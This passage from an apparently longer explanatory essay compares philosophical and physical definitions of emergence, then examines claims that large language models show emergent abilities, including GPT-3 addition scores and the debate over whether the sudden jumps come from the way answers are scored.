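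$$\Phi\big(E_{\text{micro}}(a)\big) = E_{\text{macro}}\big(\Phi(a)\big)$$

This means that predicting the future in full detail and then discarding the details gives the same answer as discarding them first and predicting with the coarse theory. The equation may hold only approximately, and only under certain conditions.

Suppose a spring joins two balls that drift along a line in empty space. The 1-kilogram ball is at 0 metres and moves at 6 metres a second, and the 3-kilogram ball is at 4 metres and moves at 2 metres a second. Their centre of mass is at 3 metres and moves at 3 metres a second. Ten seconds later it will be at 33 metres, however the spring has stretched and shrunk, because the spring exerts equal and opposite forces on the balls. Its position and speed are therefore enough to predict where it will go.

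The position and speed of the lighter ball are not enough to predict its motion, because the pull of the spring depends on where the other ball is. Most ways of discarding information fail like this, so we learn something substantial about a system when one of them works. Carroll and Parola give the example of the Earth's orbit, which astronomers can predict without knowing where each of the Earth's particles is. Physicists call a theory that works at one scale without smaller-scale details an effective theory.

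Carroll and Parola distinguish several types of emergence:

- Featureless emergence needs no division into parts. Classical mechanics emerges in this way from quantum mechanics, in which entangled particles have no separate states.
- In local emergence, each large-scale object consists of a particular group of neighbouring parts. It is "direct" if a short formula gives the coarse state, and "incompressible" if people need an explicit list of which detailed states count.
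- In nonlocal emergence, large-scale variables depend on widely scattered parts. A treaty between two countries is one example.
- Augmented emergence adds large-scale variables that the parts do not determine. This is close to irreducible emergence, and the two authors see no reason in current physics to expect it.

The distinction between direct and incompressible emergence replaces talk of surprise. Whether a glider surprises someone depends on the person, but the length of the shortest description of the map does not. (Krakauer and colleagues use coarse-graining to judge claims about language models.)

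### A subset of the causal powers

Jessica Wilson defines emergence in terms of the causal powers of properties. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) defines a power as what a property contributes to producing effects. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass. Wilson calls a property Weakly emergent if it depends on a physical property that is present at the same time and has a proper subset of that property's causal powers, meaning some but not all of them.

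For example, suppose someone trains one pigeon to peck at anything red and another to peck only at scarlet. A scarlet card makes both peck. The card is red because it is scarlet, but being red has fewer powers than being scarlet, since it can affect only the first pigeon.

This suggests a reply to Kim's argument that emergent properties would have no effects. If the powers of a pain are among those of the underlying brain state, the two do not compete to cause the same movement. As an opponent can object, the pain then adds nothing to what the brain state would have done anyway, but the definition does not require emergent properties to have new powers. The pain is distinctive because of the powers it lacks. If a slightly different brain state would also have been painful and led to the same movement, it is informative to say that the movement happened because of the pain.

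### Three cases

The definitions differ on which of three simple cases are emergent. The first is a glider, a pattern of five living cells in the Game of Life that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The second is helium gas in a sealed, insulated container. The third is water that freezes because someone cools it.

| Definition | Movement of a glider | Temperature of a gas | Freezing of water |
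|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on organization (Wimsatt) | yes | no | yes |
| Derivable only by simulation | no, if it is alone | no | unknown |
| Novel and robust | depends on the comparison class | yes, in the looser sense of "novel" | yes |
| Coarse-graining | yes, incompressible | yes, direct | yes, except for when it starts |
| Subset of causal powers | yes, unless it is itself a lower-level property | same | same |

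Some of these verdicts are the philosophers' and physicists' own, such as Bedau's on the glider and Carroll and Parola's on the glider and temperature. The rest follow from applying the definitions.

The glider's movement depends on organization, since the R pentomino also has five living cells but behaves differently. But a lone glider is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Every four steps it returns to the same shape one cell further along, so we can calculate that it will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps. People usually have to run the game, however, to find out whether a random grid will produce a glider within a hundred steps. Whether a pattern is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense therefore depends on the starting state as well as on the pattern.

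In Butterfield's terms, the glider's movement is novel compared with single cells, which stay where they are. It is robust to changes in distant cells until their effects reach the glider, but not to a switch to the rule of 3-3 Life, under which the same five cells die out after five steps.

Until the glider runs into something, anyone who knows its position, direction and current shape can predict its path and ignore the rest of the grid, so the glider passes the test of coarse-graining. Carroll and Parola call it incompressible because its definition can't be much shorter than an explicit description of its cells. But that description is still short, since a glider has only sixteen forms, counting rotations and reflections.

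Temperature produces the clearest disagreement. In a gas such as helium, it is proportional to the average energy of the atoms' motion:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m\overline{v^2} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$$

Here $m$ is the mass of an atom and $\overline{v^2}$ is the average squared speed of the atoms. Exchanging atoms does not affect this average. Mixing 1 gram of helium at 300 kelvin with 3 grams at 400 kelvin gives the weighted average, 375 kelvin. Temperature therefore meets Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity, at least for a thin gas with many atoms. It isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either. The energy in an insulated container stays the same, so anyone can derive tomorrow's temperature without tracking individual atoms.

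Yet temperature is one of the best examples of coarse-graining. A litre of helium at room temperature contains about 25 billion trillion atoms, but engineers can predict much of its behaviour from its temperature, pressure and volume. The atoms' average kinetic energy is also very stable in large samples. In a sample of 100 atoms, it typically differs by about 8% from the average in the surrounding gas, but in a litre the difference is less than one part in a hundred billion. Wimsatt excludes temperature from emergence because the arrangement of the atoms makes no difference. Definitions based on coarse-graining include it for nearly the same reason, since a few variables can predict the behaviour of a gas only if most of the details don't matter.

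Freezing depends on how water molecules attract one another and on how they are arranged in ice, so it is emergent in Wimsatt's sense. It is also novel, because a single molecule cannot freeze, and robust, because water from any tap can. It is harder to tell whether freezing is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Physicists use simulations to work out how water freezes from the forces between molecules, but nobody has shown that there is no shortcut. The exact pattern of crystals in an ice cube is a more plausible candidate for weak emergence than freezing itself.

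The coarse description of freezing is incomplete, because temperature and pressure don't always determine whether water is liquid or ice. At −5°C, pure water can be ice, but it can also stay liquid for a long time. Adding the proportion of ice as a variable solves most of the problem, but the moment when freezing begins still depends on where a few molecules happen to form the first crystal large enough to grow.

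Wilson's definition raises the same question in all three cases. The temperature of a gas and the exact state of all its atoms can both melt an ice cube, but only the exact state determines when a particular atom will hit the wall, so the temperature has fewer powers. A reductionist will answer that temperature is the average energy of the atoms multiplied by a constant, and that this average is already a lower-level property. In that case the two have the same powers. Wilson herself allows complicated combinations of atoms and their relations to count as lower-level. Whether temperature is emergent by her definition therefore depends on whether it is identical with such a combination, and no measurement of the gas would settle that.

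### Suddenness is not required

Whether a change is sudden depends on what someone compares it with. When water freezes, its volume jumps by about 9% as the temperature passes 0°C, but the change is slow when compared with time. A litre of water at 0°C has to lose about 334 kilojoules to become ice, which takes nearly an hour in a freezer that removes 100 joules a second.

None of the five definitions mentions a sudden change, and each includes gradual or steady cases. The total gain of Wimsatt's parallel amplifiers is emergent in his sense, and it changes smoothly if someone slowly turns one up. The centre of mass of the two balls moves steadily. Bedau's R pentomino grows irregularly for hundreds of steps before it settles. Wilson's definition compares the powers that two properties have at the same time, so it cannot require any change.

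Butterfield's definition might seem to need a jump, because he deduces phase transitions as jumps in infinite systems. But another of his examples is a roulette wheel. Suppose the wheel has $N$ red and $N$ black sectors in alternation, beginning with red, and the ball is more likely to stop late in the circle than early, with a probability density of $2x$ at a fraction $x$ of the way round. The chance of red is then

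$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4N}$$

With one sector of each colour, the chance is 25%. With 18 of each, as on a real wheel, it is 48.6%, and with 100 of each it is 49.75%. With other smooth distributions, the chance also approaches a half as the sectors get narrower. Equal chances for red and black are novel compared with a wheel of few sectors, and they are robust because they hardly depend on how the croupier spins the wheel. They appear gradually, without a threshold.

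Under some definitions, a sudden change is not enough for emergence. Bedau describes a game called All Life, in which every cell is alive after the first step, whatever the starting pattern. A half-dead grid fills up at once, but anyone can predict this without a simulation. McKenzie includes discontinuities among the characteristics that nobody has shown to be either necessary or sufficient for novelty.

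### What "consistent with reduction" means

Four of the definitions combine dependence on a lower level with some independence from it, which Bedau calls the two hallmarks of emergence. Butterfield's definition requires novelty and robustness, which are a kind of independence, but it does not require dependence, and he cites quantum entanglement as a case of emergence without supervenience. All five definitions need someone to specify what the emergent property is compared with, whether that is a set of parts, a rule, a comparison class, a detailed theory or a physical property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reductionism as rejecting the independence of the higher level. If reductionism rejects every kind of independence, it conflicts with all five definitions. They are consistent with reduction only in narrower senses of the term, which differ between definitions.

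Wimsatt requires a causal explanation in terms of the parts and their interactions, which need not be a deduction. Bedau requires a derivation, but admits that it may contain so much accidental detail that nobody can grasp how it works. Someone can therefore fully derive the fate of the R pentomino and still feel they have no explanation of it. Butterfield requires a strict logical deduction, though it may describe an infinite system that does not exist.

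For Carroll and Parola, reduction is a relation between two theories' predictions, and it does not always involve parts. When classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics, the detailed theory may have no separate parts for Wimsatt's conditions to apply to. The equation that relates the two theories can also hold before anyone knows why. An engineer could discover by trial and error that three variables are enough to predict a machine's behavior, and explain why only years later.

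Wilson's definition differs from the others because she treats reductionism as a rival view, on which a rock or a person is identical with some configuration of atoms. If reductionism is right about temperature, temperature is not Weakly emergent, however well physicists can explain it. Her definition is still consistent with physicalism, the view that everything depends completely on the physical, and it allows a Weakly emergent property to be explained by the parts of the thing that has it.

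## What machine-learning researchers mean by an emergent ability

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word "emergent" from physics. Wei and colleagues start from the general definition that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". They adapted it from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and trace it to Anderson's *More Is Different*. For language models, they narrow it to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and this narrower definition became widely used. McKenzie reports that other researchers cited Wei and colleagues' paper more than 5,500 times in four years.

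### What Wei and colleagues measured

Wei and colleagues collected scores from several existing families of models. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. OpenAI's GPT-3 family has eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA has thirteen sizes and its PaLM has three, while DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla have four each. They plotted each model as a point on a graph, with training computation on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. An emergent ability appears as a flat stretch near chance followed by a rise.

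Their examples include arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and the 57 subjects of MMLU. Another is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it at any size, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that their network's design or training method was the cause. Google's largest PaLM model, trained with about eight times as much computation as the largest GPT-3, then scored above chance without the changes OpenAI had suggested. Chance-level scores at every size tested therefore don't rule out that a larger model will have the ability.

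Two co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They thought any fixed rule for what counts as "near random" would be just as subjective. Some tasks improved smoothly, and on others no model beat chance. They could not place 40 tasks, often because the results were too noisy. One task they classed as emergent, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions, so a single answer changed the score by three percentage points.

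Other people might sort the tasks differently. Wei and colleagues list a task about the periodic table among the smooth improvements, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, reports that the developers of BIG-Bench counted it among the tasks with a sudden jump. The two groups may have used different models or scoring rules. The survey also credits the 2022 paper with a catalogue of 137 emergent abilities, an often-repeated number. According to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, that count is Jason Wei's own, and 67 of the 137 abilities come from BIG-Bench.

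Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it helps only above a certain model size. For example, prompting a LaMDA model to write out intermediate steps before its answer improved its results only at around 100 billion parameters. Thresholds vary widely. Training LaMDA models to write out their working for eight-digit addition already helped at 40 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 needed 13 billion to begin doing three-digit addition without writing out its working. The threshold therefore depends on the model, task and method, so there is no single size at which models learn to add.

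### The addition figures

The three-digit addition scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The researchers gave each model 2,000 random problems, showed it 50 solved examples before each one, and accepted only exactly correct answers. They also tested the models on words with their letters cycled round, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", and on words spelled backwards. The scores were:

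| Parameters | Three-digit addition | Cycled letters | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 4.6% | 0.00% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 10.7% | 0.00% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 14.5% | 0.17% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 16.7% | 0.24% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21.9% | 0.30% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 27.7% | 0.42% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 37.9% | 0.44% |

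The same eight models produced a jump, a steady climb and a nearly flat line. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares such differences to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a whole season. A model's average performance over all text can improve smoothly even if one skill does not.

A blind guess at a three-digit sum is right at most about once in 1,000 attempts. The model with 6.7 billion parameters got 18 problems out of 2,000 right, about nine times as many as guessing would give, yet Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 13 billion. At that size the model still got about eleven problems in twelve wrong. They therefore call an ability "absent" when performance is close to chance and "present" when it is clearly above chance, even if the model is still unreliable. The score also depends on the prompt. The largest model got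 65.5% with one solved example and 34.2% with none.

These figures are now out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of simple addition problems right without special training in arithmetic. The problems differed from those OpenAI used in 2020, but the gap in scores is too large for that to matter much.

Whether these newer models are "smaller" than GPT-3 depends on the measure. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of text. For the largest GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, that gives

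$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

Meta trained LLaMA 3 8B, one of the three newer models, on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations. The model has 22 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, but its training took more than twice as much computation. OLMo 2 7B, another of the three, has fewer parameters than GPT-3 and also took less computation, because its developers trained it on only about 4 trillion tokens.

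Wei and colleagues had already found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Their definition therefore works only within a family of models. If it covered all models, three-digit addition would no longer be emergent, because some small models can do it and some larger ones can't.

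### Other uses of the word

The computer scientists Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, distinguish four uses of "emergent" in research on language models:

1. The model has a property that nobody explicitly trained it to have.
2. The model learned the property from its training data.
3. Smaller models lack the property and larger models have it.
4. The property appears sharply as models grow, at a size that nobody foresaw.

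An ability can be learned from the training data without being explicitly trained for, although the two have been described as opposites. Nobody set GPT-3 exercises in addition, but the internet text it was trained on contains many sums. When OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 addition problems, they found only 17. The model also often got answers wrong by failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than memory. So GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers, but had presumably learned to add from other sums in the text.

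"Not explicitly trained for" is ambiguous. It could mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any ability is emergent in this sense, because nobody has a good method for ruling out such material in a huge collection of text. It could also mean that the data contained such material without the developers knowing. In that case, Rogers and Luccioni write, training a model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". They give the example of ChatGPT producing plausible (though often illegal) chess moves, as one would expect given how many games people have posted online.

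This is a good objection to the view that abilities come from nowhere. It is weaker against Wei and colleagues, who say only that developers did not explicitly include these tasks in training. Rogers and Luccioni have a separate objection to them: if the training data resembles the test, a larger model may do better just because it can store more of that data.

An explainer by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that Wei and colleagues' formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both matter to their argument. Professional basketball players, for example, have abilities they lacked at age five, which they acquired through many small improvements. These abilities seem to fit the formal definition, but Wei and colleagues do not accept gradual improvement as emergence. When GPT-3 set new records on a trivia test, they called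 the ability "not necessarily emergent" because the scores had risen smoothly.

Abilities that meet one criterion and fail another are easy to find. Nobody trained GPT-3 to unscramble cycled letters, and OpenAI's researchers thought such an artificial task was unlikely to appear in its training data, yet scores rose steadily as the models got larger. Researchers did train models specifically to do eight-digit addition with written working, but Wei and colleagues still list it as an emergent ability.

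Suddenness is the hardest criterion to check because there are so few models to compare. On MMLU, the Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The next larger models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion, did much better. These results don't show whether the ability appeared at once or gradually between those sizes. Rogers and Luccioni expect that models of intermediate size would show a smooth transition, and they also find it convincing that the way researchers score answers can produce a jump.

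Berti and colleagues call Wei and colleagues' definition the most used in the academic literature. They also describe a looser usage, common in the media, in which "emergent abilities" means in-context learning, or picking up a task from the examples in a prompt. Their survey begins with Lewes and Anderson, and they conclude that researchers disagree more about where to look for emergence than about what it is. Most of the dispute has been about benchmark curves, but a sudden rise in a curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They would rather ask whether a simple mechanism inside the network explains the ability, and they report that nobody has checked this for most of the 137 abilities.

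### Comparing models or explaining one

Of the four uses that Rogers and Luccioni list, two relate a model to its training and two relate it to models of other sizes. None concerns how a model's abilities depend on its own parts. Broad and Wimsatt were interested in a single system, so they could have asked their questions about the largest GPT-3 even if OpenAI had never trained another model. Wei and colleagues' definition could not have been applied to it without smaller models for comparison.

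In the terms of Wimsatt's composition function, the score $s$ of one particular model on a fixed test depends on its parameters $\theta_1$ to $\theta_N$:

$$s = F(\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_N)$$

Wimsatt would want to know what $F$ is like, for instance whether exchanging two parameters changes the score. Wei and colleagues' graphs show how $s$ varies with computation, and so roughly with $N$, across separately trained models. We can learn very little about $F$ from these graphs alone.

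Suppose a company sells lists of facts instead of neural networks. Every list begins with the same 10,000 facts about history and geography, and longer lists continue with the sums of the million pairs of numbers below 1,000. On a test of these sums, a list of 10,000 entries scores 0%, a list of 90,000 scores 8%, and a list of 810,000 scores 80%. Addition is therefore an emergent ability of the lists by Wei and colleagues' definition. But within any one list, each stored sum raises the score by the same amount, wherever it stands and whatever the other entries are, so the score is aggregative in Wimsatt's sense and not emergent. GPT-3 is evidently not such a list, but we know that from its mistakes and from the search of its training data, not from how its score rises with size.

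The opposite case is just as easy to construct. GPT-3's scores on cycled letters rise too steadily for Wei and colleagues to call the ability emergent. Yet if someone shuffled the parameters of any of the eight models at random, it would produce nonsense, so the ability depends on organization in the smallest model as much as in the largest. (Some exchanges are harmless. Swapping two artificial neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes nothing, just as swapping two parallel branches of amplifiers leaves the total gain the same.)

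Researchers used "emergent" to describe the relation between a network and its parts long before 2022. Berti and colleagues quote the physicist John Hopfield, who wrote in 1982 that useful computation can emerge as a collective property of many simple neurons. His networks could recover a whole stored memory from a fragment of it, although no single neuron held the memory. CSET distinguishes this older sense from the sudden appearance of abilities as models scale. It notes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in the older sense, because programmers design only the basic structure and the training method. It adds that strong emergence certainly does not apply to deep learning.

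Rogers and Luccioni also briefly consider the philosophical notion of emergence. They think it fits language models because at present nobody can explain what a model knows from its parameters, but they add that the same is true of much simpler networks, so it does not make large language models special. This limit on current research does not establish irreducible emergence, which would require that even Broad's archangel could not give such an explanation.

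### Why a larger model is not a larger lump of uranium

In physics the two kinds of question often go together, which may be why a slogan like "more is different" seems to cover both. A large collection of particles contains the same kinds of particles as a small one, so comparing the collections also shows how the number and arrangement of the parts can affect the behavior of the whole.

Critical mass, Wimsatt's example of a property that fails his condition on size, looks a lot like a jump in benchmark scores, although neither he nor Wei and colleagues make the comparison. Suppose that each splitting of a nucleus in a lump of uranium causes on average $k$ further splittings. If a million nuclei split at the start, the number that split $n$ generations later is

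$$10^6 \times k^n$$

As the lump gets bigger, a smaller share of the neutrons escapes, so $k$ rises smoothly. But the outcome changes drastically when $k$ passes 1. After 500 generations, the number of neutrons is about 40 if $k$ is 0.98, and about 20 billion if $k$ is 1.02. Someone who measured only the final number for lumps of different sizes would see almost no neutrons up to a certain size, and then a huge number. This change is sudden, but a physicist can predict it by calculating the critical mass without assembling it, because the nuclei in a large lump obey the same laws as those in a small one.

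The comparison fails because a larger model is trained separately, not built by adding parts to a smaller one. When a physicist pushes two harmless 30-kilogram lumps together into one sphere, the nuclei stay the same, so their number and arrangement must be responsible for the reaction. The physicist can also take the sphere apart and get the original lumps back. OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters each from scratch, and the larger one has 96 layers of computation instead of 40. Removing 162 billion parameters from the larger model would not produce the smaller one.

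Krakauer and colleagues also contrast physical systems with systems that learn. In physics and chemistry, emergent properties typically come from adding or rearranging simple, nearly identical components. In a language model, training adapts each component individually to an enormous amount of text. They therefore think a claim of emergence in a language model has to describe the model's internal mechanisms as well as its overall behaviour.

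In this respect, a family of language models is more like a series of animals than a growing lump of metal. An elephant isn't made by adding cells to a mouse, and a biologist who learns a great deal by comparing the two still wouldn't attribute the trunk to the number of cells. Similarly, developers who plot scores against size are studying what their training method produces when they give it more parameters and computation, rather than the effect of size alone. This is useful to know before paying for the next model.

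To test Wimsatt's size condition on a language model, researchers would have to add parts to a single model or remove them. Developers who enlarge a trained network usually train it further, which changes the old parameters too. Compression comes closer to the test because the scores before and after belong to the same model, although it rounds the parameters instead of removing them. Berti and colleagues review studies in which researchers store a trained model's parameters with less and less precision. Beyond a certain point performance collapses instead of declining gradually, and larger models can be compressed further before this happens.

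## Whether sudden gains are produced by the way answers are scored

A test score can rise sharply while the skill behind it improves steadily. Suppose a student gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time, and a year later 90% of the time. If mistakes in different digits are independent, the share of completely correct answers goes from 8% to 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported emergent abilities arose this way, because researchers chose scores that exaggerate steady improvements. A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still calls the suddenness of these abilities contested.

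### From a smooth loss to a steep score

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the scaling laws. In their simplest case, a model's loss per token on a task falls with its number of parameters $N$ as

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so this probability is

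$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

If an answer consists of $L$ tokens, each right or wrong independently of the others, the exact-match score is

$$p(N)^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

The token edit distance, by contrast, is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. It is roughly $L(1-p)$, so halving the chance of an error on each token halves the distance.

The table applies both scores to five-token answers from an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

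| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average wrong tokens out of five | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 13.5% | 4.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 36.8% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 60.7% | 2.0 | 8.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 77.9% | 1.1 | 28.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88.2% | 0.6 | 53.5% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the smallest models onward, while the exact-match score appears flat until about a billion parameters. On a test of 200 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly get none right, and the next smallest would get one or two. A second cause of apparent jumps, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is therefore that tests have too few questions to measure the low scores of small models. A third is that developers train too few large models to show the stages in between.

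Multiple-choice scoring can also produce a jump, even though the model doesn't have to get a string of tokens right. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. If there are two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1. The average grade on a whole test jumps only if many questions change from 0 to 1 at about the same model size, and rises gradually if they change at different sizes.

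### Three tests of the explanation

In early 2023, outsiders could query four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples before each problem. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the models improved smoothly. By generating extra problems, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. As answers got longer, the exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically, as $p^L$ implies.

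Because the answers were the same, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two curves. But each curve has just four points, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a sudden improvement in that gap would look much like a gradual one.

A better edit distance also may not mean that a model is better at adding. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* defends partial credit with the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. If each digit is a token, however, 376 and 978 are equally far from the right answer, 378, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. A model that has learned only how many digits an answer should have will also get a better edit distance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about how a score relates to mastery of the task, and not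 only about the score's mathematical form.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. For each combination of a task, a way of scoring it and a family of models, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an "emergence score" that the developers of BIG-Bench had proposed. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the models' results in order of size, the score is

$$\pm\frac{\max y_i - \min y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

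with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. It compares the total change with a typical step from one model to the next. Out of 39 ways of scoring, at most 5 produced any possible case of emergence. The researchers then looked at the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled as emergent by hand. More than 92% of them appeared under just two ways of scoring, exact match and the multiple-choice grade.

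Berti and colleagues object that the threshold for the emergence score was too strict. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below the threshold, even though the last step looks like a jump. The score also depends heavily on how many small models a family has. GPT-3's eight results on three-digit addition give a score of about 320, because most of the steps between models are tiny, but the three largest models alone give 1.6.

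The figure of 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two ways of scoring are. If most BIG-Bench tasks used one of them, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if scoring had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps are missing under the others. They also warn that some curves will jump by chance, because BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 ways of scoring and 10 families of models, which makes 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

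They also rescored answers from one model family, Google's LaMDA, on four tasks where its multiple-choice grade had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that changing the score always removes the jumps. They list tasks that they say still show discontinuities, including modular arithmetic (which works like the hours on a clock), the periodic table, and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

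For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no reports of abrupt transitions. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs with an error below a suitable fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several characters in a row correctly.

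The vision experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it did so in language models. The researchers write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### GPT-3's addition scores, digit by digit

OpenAI's results for three-digit addition allow a rough check. If an answer consists of three equally difficult, independent digits, the share of correct digits is the cube root of the exact-match score. The models with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored about 1%, 8% and 80%, so they would have got about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. That share rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size, by about 22 percentage points for the first doubling and an average of 13 for each of the nearly four doublings after that.

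The simple power law above fits less well when all eight models are included. From the smallest model to the one with 6.7 billion parameters, the implied shares are 11%, 17%, 14%, 18%, 20% and 21%. Over this range, a more than fiftyfold increase in size adds only 10 percentage points, but the next doubling adds more than 20. Among these six models, each doubling in size cuts the loss implied by the shares by about 5%, but from 6.7 billion parameters onwards each doubling cuts it by nearly half. Under the power law, every doubling would cut the loss by the same percentage.

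Chance can't explain this bend, because the model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 18 problems out of 2,000 and the next one solved 168. Taking the cube root makes the rise much less steep, but something still seems to change around 7 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Ethan Caballero and others that would fit this, in which power laws can have breaks and some emergent abilities are real. They think both explanations could be true, for different abilities.

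OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the existing results fit either a gradual or a sudden gain. If the share of correct digits rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, a model with 48 billion parameters would have got about 68% of the digits and 32% of the sums right. If the ability appeared suddenly, the same model would have got close to 8% or close to 80% of the sums right.

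The assumption of independence matters even more. If every wrong answer has only one wrong digit, a model that gets 8% of the sums right gets 69% of the digits right. If every wrong answer is wrong in all three digits, it gets only 8% of the digits right. For a model that gets 80% of the sums right, the corresponding figures are 93% and 80%. Between the two largest models, the share of correct digits could therefore have risen by as little as 11 percentage points or as much as 85. Finding the actual rise would require counting the correct digits in the models' answers.

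Longer sums show that some digits are harder than others. In results reproduced in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest model got 25.5% of four-digit sums and 9.3% of five-digit sums right. If it had got each digit right 93% of the time, whatever the length of the numbers, it would have scored about 75% and 70%.

The answer to a three-digit addition problem can also have four digits. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the example of 556 plus 497, which is 1053, and about half of all sums of two random numbers below 1,000 have four digits. If every answer had four digits, the implied shares of correct digits for the three largest models would be 32%, 53% and 95%, a rise similar to the one for three digits.

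A more basic difficulty is that language models produce tokens, not digits. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that models with a fixed vocabulary divide large numbers in unpredictable ways. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a number with seven to nine digits into three tokens, so one token can hold three digits. A three-digit answer could then be a single token, in which case $L$ is 1 and multiplying the chances for separate tokens cannot explain a jump. Digits may still be reasonable parts to choose, since *Modular Arithmetic* found that newer models process the positions of a number separately even when their tokens hold several digits.

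### Jumps that remain under other scores

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about exact match. For three BIG-Bench tasks on which models write their own answers, they plotted the results under every score BIG-Bench provides, including some that give partial credit. The jump was visible under all of them, so they concluded that exact match can't be the whole explanation.

But scores that give partial credit can still change sharply. One of these scores, BLEU, compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer, and multiplies the results. A perfect three-word answer contains no run of four words, so its BLEU score can be zero. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a version of another score, ROUGE, and found that both drop sharply when the error rate rises slightly. They did not examine a third score that Wei and colleagues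 used, BLEURT, which comes from a trained neural network.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tried more thoroughly to separate the effects of the models from those of the scoring. They suggested comparing models by their pre-training loss instead of their size, since a small model with a lot of training can be better than a large one with little. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same type of network, vocabulary and mixture of text.

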